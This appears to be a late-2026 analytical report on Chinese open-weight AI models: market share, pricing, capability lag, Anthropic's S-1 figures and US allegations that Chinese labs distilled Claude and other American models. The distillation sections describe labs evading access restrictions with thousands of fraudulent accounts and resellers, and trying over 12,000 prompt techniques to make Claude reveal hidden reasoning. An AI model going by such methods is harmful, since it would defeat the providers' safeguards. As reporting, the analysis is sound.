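The big American cloud companies could make Chinese models much easier to buy. Many companies would rather buy a model from a supplier that already handles their billing and legal compliance. In August 2026 Moonshot was reportedly in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3, and was asking for up to 30% of the revenue (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Moonshot and NVIDIA Talks Show Chinese AI Models Moving Into the Enterprise*).

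### Downloads, tokens and the 46% claim

It is much harder to say how common such cases are. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before. About 86,000 of those downloads were in the US. The increase shows a burst of curiosity, but people can download a free app and never pay for anything.

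In late July 2026, the five most used models over the previous month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are people who like to compare models and switch between them. A bank with an Anthropic contract sends its requests directly to Anthropic or through its cloud provider, so they don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

Chinese models reportedly carry 46% of US enterprise traffic. In *Chinese AI Models*, Pritchard (2026) repeats this figure in a headline but warns there that "the real story is messier". The figure is a share of tokens, not of companies using Chinese models or of money spent on them.

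The word "enterprise" is also a problem because nobody can observe all the tokens that American companies use. Anthropic, OpenAI, the cloud providers and the companies with private servers each see only their own. Any such percentage has to come from a sample, and a sample from a marketplace like OpenRouter would lean heavily towards cheap models. The 46% is best treated as unconfirmed.

Even if it were right, it would be a poor guide to revenue. Pritchard also writes that Chinese models are 36 to 55 times cheaper. If American companies used 54 million tokens from American models at $1 per million and 46 million from Chinese models at a thirty-sixth of that price, they would spend $54 on the American models and about $1.28 on the Chinese ones, or 2% of the total. If the Chinese models cost 30% as much as the American ones, their share of the spending would be about 20%. When an American company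 hosts the Chinese model, much of that money stays in the US.

### Prices and a monthly bill

The price gap among the best models is narrower than Pritchard's figures suggest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared list prices with scores on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model at 60% of its price, and two points below Fable 5 at 30% of its price. Much larger ratios come from comparing a small, cheap Chinese model with the most expensive American one.

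This table shows what a software company would pay if its agents read 10 billion tokens a month and wrote 1 billion. The first two rows use the launch prices of Qwen3.8-Max and K3. The other two show what a closed model would cost if K3's price were 60% or 30% of the closed model's, the two ratios that Mozilla found.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
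|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2 | $6 | $26,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $45,000 |
| Closed model, K3 at 60% of its price | $5 | $25 | $75,000 |
| Closed model, K3 at 30% of its price | $10 | $50 | $150,000 |

Moving from the most expensive option to K3 would save the company $105,000 a month, or about $1.26 million a year. That is a lot of money for a start-up, but a large company might be willing to pay it if the closed model saved its programmers enough time.

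The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and an agent that makes mistakes uses more because it has to try again. Anthropic says customers can complete a task with Claude Opus 5.5 for about 40% less than with Opus 5, and Huxiu argues that this matters more to buyers of agents than the price per million tokens. A saving of that size would cut the $75,000 bill to about $45,000, which is what the company would pay for K3. A closed lab can therefore compete on cost by making its models waste fewer tokens, without cutting its list prices.

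### How far behind the open models are

How much customers give up by choosing an open model depends on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the performance of closed ones. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

He measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, then counting the days from that model's release to the release of the open model's weights. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

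The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and Fable 5.1's result was 93 days old, so Raschka gives that as the current lag. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 by then.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla says either kind of model will do for tasks below about eight hours of work, which fits the pattern of companies using Chinese models for routine tasks.

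The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. This is probably because developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the lag a company would see on problems of its own that are unfamiliar to the model. All these estimates exclude models that the labs have built but not released.

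It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Open models were far behind in 2023, when SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored Meta's Llama 2 at 39.9 on a combination of four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a similar comparison and GPT-4o 95.5. In Raschka's data, the lag has moved up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Open models were already close to the frontier before the sell-off, and the closest was American. The bigger change since then is that Chinese companies have taken the lead among open models.

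### Whether American labs have lost business

A short lag should worry companies that sell access to closed models. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, so their makers have little time to earn the money back. The best models are also much alike, which pushes prices down, and Chinese developers give similar ones away. By contrast, PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* argues that although a benchmark lead lasts six to twelve months, companies have built Claude Code so deeply into how they write and check software that a substitute model would not displace it.

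The best evidence on how far Chinese open models have changed the market is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers.

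Most of this revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. They could quickly cut their spending if they found something cheaper, but they have increased it. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had in the earlier period. More than 11,900 of its customers now spend at least $100,000 a year. The evidence up to June 2026 favours PitchBook's view.

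But that period ended before K3 came out. Anthropic told investors that its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing 144% in the second. In dollars, it added about $5.2 billion in the third quarter, down from about $6.8 billion in the second. The timing of this slowdown could support the claim that Chinese models are taking Anthropic's customers.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers had trouble with Fable's data-retention rules. Demand may also dip in the summer. This explanation seems more likely to be the main one, since customers who pay for the strongest model have more reason to move to OpenAI than to a model that is months behind. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter,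 about the same as in the first half, so there is no sign yet of the squeeze on margins that Nathan Lambert expects from open models.

In the filing, Anthropic describes cheap competitors as a future risk. It warns that rivals may copy its models, through distillation or other means, which could make Claude less distinctive and let those rivals launch products at lower cost, according to Zhou. It also warns that stricter regulation in the West could help competitors in less regulated places move faster. These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm, because companies that sell shares list almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list runs to 94 pages by Parekh's count.

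The filing can't show whether Anthropic would have grown faster or charged more without Chinese models, and it covers only one lab. OpenAI has published nothing as detailed, and a company with more casual users may be more exposed to a free alternative. Still, Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese open models have already taken much of the closed labs' business. Chinese models have more likely taken routine work that customers would otherwise have given to cheaper American models, or not given to AI at all.

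Chinese competition is only one of the pressures on prices. Parekh expects OpenAI to undercut Anthropic's prices, using the newly public figures on Anthropic's margins. If Claude becomes cheaper in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the cut is due to Moonshot and how much to OpenAI.

### American open-weight models

OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, which Sherwood News describes as following DeepSeek's lead. Chinese developers stayed ahead of American ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, and all four listed between February and August 2026 are Chinese: K3 and three versions of GLM.

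American open models were also much smaller for most of that time. According to a Hugging Face report that Chen cites, the largest Chinese open model each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, with 952 billion. Hugging Face gives Inkling as an example of an American model that builds on Chinese models or uses other material from Chinese labs.

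Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is a stronger competitor. It scores 323 on the index that Raschka uses, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. It ranks ahead of K3, whose score a closed model had matched by April, but behind K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, an American company that wants open weights but won't use Chinese ones now gives up about three months of progress.

Nvidia and Amazon can afford to give models away because they make their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both gain when more people run AI, whoever made the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable source of income. Amazon is now giving away a model that matches what Anthropic was selling in June, even though it is one of Anthropic's main investors and Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from it.

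## Who distilled whose models: the evidence

Most of the evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models comes from the American companies' server logs, which nobody else can check. Outsiders can read what Chinese researchers have published about their methods and test the finished models for signs that they were trained on another model's outputs, though the results of such tests are easy to misread.

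There is strong evidence that several Chinese labs collected Claude's outputs on a very large scale, but weaker evidence about which released models they trained with those outputs. The best-known accusation, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, has the least public evidence.

### The accusations in order

OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

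On February 23 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges. In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million.

The US government made similar accusations over the same months. In April the State Department ordered a worldwide effort to publicise what it called theft from American AI labs by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). On July 22 Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also accused Moonshot of building an internal system that switched between access routes to avoid detection, according to DW.

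Two longer documents followed in September. Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese labs in its report on the misuse of Claude. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from the accusation as reported.

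| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Scale | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from early 2025 | DeepSeek | – | – | Employees' efforts to evade access restrictions |
| Google, February 2026 | – | – | 100,000 queries in one attack | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 exchanges | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched to senior staff's public profiles |
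| | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | – |
| Kratsios, July 2026 | Moonshot | – | – | Undisclosed "information" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Metadata and account patterns, for all seven labs |
| | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | |
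| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | |
| | SenseTime, MiniMax | – | – | |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges | Technical basis not published |

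The September totals cover different lengths of time, so daily averages compare the labs more fairly. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek 860,000, Moonshot 250,000, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000. DeepSeek's average comes from two weeks in July that may have been unusually busy.

DeepSeek's figures also changed more than anyone else's. In February Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it. At its July rate, DeepSeek sent that many about every four hours. Its use of Claude may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have missed a lot of it earlier.

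The exchange totals measure how heavily the labs used Claude, and a lab would have ended up with fewer finished training examples than exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Labs also had Claude grade answers and write tasks.

### Alibaba's two totals

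Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba differ by about 122 million exchanges. Anthropic does not mention the June figure in its September report, so any explanation has to be inferred from the dates and the arithmetic.

Part of the difference must be timing, because the letter was sent in June and could not have included July. But Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so July could have added at most about 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the figure in the letter. Either much of that traffic arrived after Anthropic had done its counting for the letter, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba. Anthropic had good reason to revise its count, since Alibaba had used two pools of accounts and quickly moved its requests to the second when Anthropic banned the first, a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Adding the two totals together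 would probably count some exchanges twice.

### How Anthropic identified the labs

A lab that buys access through resellers hides behind thousands of accounts in other people's names. Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior on their platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods.

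Anthropic has not published the metadata, so nobody else can check the matches. Chinese engineers' names may appear in the records simply because they use Claude for their own programming, as engineers elsewhere do. Anthropic answers that distillation looks different from ordinary work. It says it saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

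The MiniMax case has the best supporting detail. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

Attributing the traffic to the right company is harder when several companies use the same resellers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One reseller network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic could therefore be right about the overall scale and still assign some exchanges to the wrong company.

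A lab can also distil Claude without sending it prompts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic also believes MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, none of MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations. The choice of models is some evidence for this, but the reseller could also exist simply to make money.

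Server logs show that a lab collected a model's answers but much less about how it used them, and Anthropic's confidence about that use varies by lab. It states without qualification that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but says Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training. Anthropic had an unusually direct view of SenseTime's distillation work because SenseTime had Claude write the software for it, then launch and monitor the training runs.

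Many of the labs particularly wanted reasoning traces, and they looked for instructions that would make Claude write out its hidden reasoning. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked.

The US agencies' list mostly matches Anthropic's. Both include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, while Anthropic adds Xiaomi and SenseTime and the agencies add StepFun. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the overlap is weaker evidence than if the two had investigated separately. The inclusion of StepFun suggests that the agencies had other sources too. The agencies say StepFun distilled several Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model.

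### Users' requests passed to Claude

Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training.

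According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from a coding tool made by someone else, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded some of those requests to Opus. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 such requests. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect sessions from foreign developers, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Xiaomi could equally have run the trial to win customers and thought of reusing their sessions afterwards.

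The contents of the forwarded requests support Anthropic's claim that the customers didn't know where their requests were going. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An IT operator working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry exposed live passwords for a government database through DeepSeek. Neither would knowingly have sent such material to an American company. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

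Distillation may not have been the only motive. In July Moonshot was so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscriptions, and forwarding requests would have let it serve more people. A capacity shortage doesn't explain the saved exchanges, or Xiaomi's replays, which served no customers. Forwarding also wasn't the main source of Moonshot's traffic. It came to about 30,000 requests a day in the period Anthropic describes, roughly an eighth of Moonshot's daily average from May to July.

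This accusation is easier to test than the others. A business that saved Kimi's or DeepSeek's answers could put the same questions to Claude and the Chinese models and compare the answers. A sudden change in style or ability for only some requests would support Anthropic's account.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the evidence comes from people who distilled American models and wrote about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Companies had written software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material.

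In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

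In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, so that a smaller model could learn to organise the agents.

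A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can use that answer repeatedly to train its own system.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

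These papers make it impossible to believe a blanket denial that Chinese companies distil American models. The Alibaba paper matters most because its researchers worked for one of the accused companies and trained models in the Qwen family. But the projects differ greatly from the campaigns Anthropic describes. The Shanghai team used about 10,000 examples, while Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The papers cover specialised or smaller models and don't describe how DeepSeek built R1 or Moonshot built K3. The researchers also published their work openly, which people running a covert operation would be unlikely to do.

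Reuters found no Chinese government document that tells companies to distil American models, although several encourage distillation in general to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The US agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a modest claim, because the researchers were publishing their methods, and it is much weaker than a claim that Beijing directed the companies.

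### Looking for a teacher in the finished model

Moonshot published K3's weights, so anyone can question the model as often as they like and look for signs that it was trained on Claude's output. The crudest sign is a model that introduces itself as Claude. This suggests that the training data included Claude's output, but it could have got there by accident. People have been posting Claude's answers in forums, code repositories and public datasets for years, so a lab that trains on the web will pick some up.

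A more careful test compares the phrases each model uses most often, how it lays out answers and which mistakes it makes. A tester can ask two models thousands of questions and measure whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. Even a strong resemblance does not show how it arose. A lab may have trained on the outputs of a third model that was itself trained on Claude's, and two labs that hire the same firms to write training examples may end up with similar models.

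A test's error rate matters a great deal when testers screen many models. Suppose that 10 out of 40 models were distilled from Claude. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag nine distilled models and three others, so a quarter of the flagged models would be false positives even though the test sounds accurate. Developers keep their training data private, which makes it hard to find out how often a test is wrong.

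A style test that finds no resemblance wouldn't clear a lab either. If the lab used Claude to score its model's attempts at a task, the test would probably miss it, because the model would learn from the scores and might never see a sentence that Claude wrote.

Kratsios did not cite a test of this kind when he accused Moonshot, and the agencies don't cite one in their account of K3. They could describe such a test without revealing secret sources, and other researchers could repeat it, because the weights are public.

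### Errors in the joint advisory

The agencies' case against DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and eight of the twelve came out after that:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025;
- previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in March and April;
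- Claude Sonnet 4, in May;
- Grok 4, in July;
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August;
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September.

DeepSeek can't have used any of these for the models that alarmed investors in January 2025. The last three were also released after the period the agencies give. Two more names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any product OpenAI sold, though the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

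On a more charitable reading, the agencies may have listed every American model that DeepSeek used over about a year and attached the list to its two most famous products. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models released through 2025, and Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5 could have contributed to those. The list could then be good evidence about DeepSeek's later models but very weak evidence about the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time for the original R1, but neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model and would have been the obvious teacher, but the agencies don't list it.

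The MiniMax allegation has the same timing problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but it released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, the dates would fit if the agencies meant a later version of M2.

The list for Moonshot has a different kind of mistake. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone may download it and train on its outputs, so it doesn't belong among the "restricted proprietary" capabilities that the agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting.

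The agencies haven't published the technical basis for their conclusions, so mistakes in the parts of the advisory that anyone can check are a reason to be more careful with the rest. None of this shows that the companies are innocent, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't depend on the advisory.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

A day after Kratsios accused Moonshot, its employee Randy Xian answered that Fable had been public for only about two weeks when K3 came out, counting from July 1. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", Xian joked, as Shen reports. The joke leaves out Fable's first release. The dates are:

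- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.
- **June 12:** the US government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic disables the model for every customer, as it explains in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- **July 1:** Anthropic restores access, the day after the government lifted its controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
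- **July 16:** Moonshot unveils K3, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Other accounts differ by a day.

Fable was available for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot would have had up to 37 days to use anything it collected in June.

Nobody could build a model of K3's size from nothing in 37 days, so Xian's joke is a fair reply to anyone who claims that Moonshot did. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing K3. A lab can train its base model over many months and add answers from a new teacher model near the end, during post-training. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which shows how quickly a lab can start collecting answers. At its average rate, Moonshot would have collected about 4.5 million exchanges in 18 days. Given the timing, Fable is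 unlikely to have played a large role in K3, but it could have played a small one.

Anthropic's own report gives little support to the accusation that Moonshot did this. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to particular labs targeted its Opus-class models. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable, even though it covers May to July, which includes every day Fable was available before K3. Anthropic says one distillation case involved Fable or a related model, but the only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu. Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking abilities, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

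Anthropic would probably know if Moonshot had taken significant data from its best public model, and it had every reason to say so. The agencies nevertheless repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They may have intelligence from inside Moonshot or from a cloud company that resells Claude. Anthropic said the "vast majority" of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, so the rest could have gone to Fable.

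The narrower accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs is much better supported. If Anthropic's logs are accurate, Moonshot was collecting answers and reasoning from Claude, mainly Opus, on a large scale in the months when it was finishing K3. It would have had little reason to keep that material out of K3. But Anthropic says only that Moonshot used the traces to train "its models" and doesn't name K3.

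### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations in February. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about its researchers' paper. Xian's post is the most direct reply from inside an accused company, but it is about Fable, not the millions of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February.

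American officials raised the collection of model outputs at a July meeting with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Days after Kratsios named Moonshot, China's Ministry of Commerce publicly rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). According to DW, the ministry said the Americans lacked a factual basis and applied a double standard, and it accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

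That last charge is at least partly true, as Nvidia's Nemotron models show. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others, including American companies, to distil it, while Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing model on Claude without permission.

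## How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Anthropic's logs may show how many answers a Chinese lab collected, but not how much those answers improved its models, because a lab can gain little from millions of exchanges or a lot from a thousand good ones. Experiments on smaller models and Chinese labs' own accounts of their training suggest that distillation saves the labs time and computing power during post-training, but probably explains only a minor part of the strength of a model like Kimi K3.

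### What a rival's text leaves out

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Suppose a teacher model has to finish the sentence "Four times £2 is". If each possible answer were one token, the model might give "£8" a probability of 90%, "eight" 9% and "£6" almost nothing.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a way to train a student to match all of these probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v, and q(v) is the student's, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

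loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and training adds up the losses at every position in the text. The loss is high when the teacher gives a token a high probability and the student gives it a low one. From this sentence the student can learn that "eight" would also fit and that "£6" would not.

A customer of Claude or GPT normally sees only "£8". Fine-tuning on that text reduces a simpler loss, in which w is the token the teacher actually wrote:

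loss = −log q(w)

This is the first formula with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 100% for a single token. The two are equal when averaged over many samples, so a lab could in principle recover the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but doing this at every position of a long answer would be far too expensive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the makers of closed models don't give customers the information that the full method requires. A rival also can't have Claude assign a probability to each token of an answer that the student wrote.

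That last restriction makes unauthorised distillation less efficient, as Alibaba's Qwen team showed with its own models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team started with an 8-billion-parameter student already fine-tuned on a larger model's text. The student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. When the team instead let the student write answers and trained it to match the larger model's probabilities for each token, the score rose to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Alibaba could do this because it had the weights of both models. It doesn't have Claude's weights, so it can't use the same method with Claude.

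### Where in training a teacher helps

A rival's model can still do several jobs besides writing answers to imitate. The examples here come from Anthropic's September report.

| Job | Stage it helps most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers and reasoning traces | Supervised fine-tuning | Alibaba converted Claude's traces into fine-tuning data for Qwen |
| Grading answers | Reinforcement learning, and choosing examples for fine-tuning | Zhipu and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers |
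| Cleaning and filtering data | Fine-tuning, and sometimes base training | Zhipu had Claude score its training data |
| Writing practice tasks | Reinforcement learning | Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests |

Labs also use distilled text in mid-training, a phase between base training and fine-tuning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes this text as a "cold start" that prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the big gains in ability. Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, so Claude's can't replace them. Nathan Lambert likewise says that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that the lab has to do it itself.

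A few worked solutions can greatly improve reinforcement learning, though. Suppose a lab has its model try each problem 64 times. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance that at least one of the 64 succeeds is about 0.6%, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. If fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions raises the success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to about 73%.

The Zyphra engineer accepts that a model needs some early success but says labs can get it without a teacher model. They can sample many answers from their own model, fine-tune it on the best ones and repeat, which takes some extra computing. In the engineer's experience, early success is rarely the main difficulty, and labs struggle more to build varied practice tasks without loopholes and to score attempts reliably.

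Claude can help with those jobs, which weakens the engineer's argument. Zhipu was using Claude to write tasks and tests, and a strong model is useful for grading essays or legal advice, where no program can check the answer. But a lab can grade attempts at mathematics and much programming automatically. Lambert also thought it "extremely unlikely" that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers live during reinforcement learning in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, because the requests were spread over so many accounts.

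### Experiments with reasoning traces

DeepSeek described the best-known experiment in its R1 paper of January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 reasoning problems with R1's worked solutions. It then fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on these examples without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%.

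DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0%. For a model of that size, distillation from a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning.

The result was different for a large model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, with no example traces, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand examples. The Zyphra engineer cites R1-Zero as proof that a lab can create a reasoning model without a teacher, and adds that Microsoft recently set out to do the same and did. But the engineer doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because so many are now on the internet.

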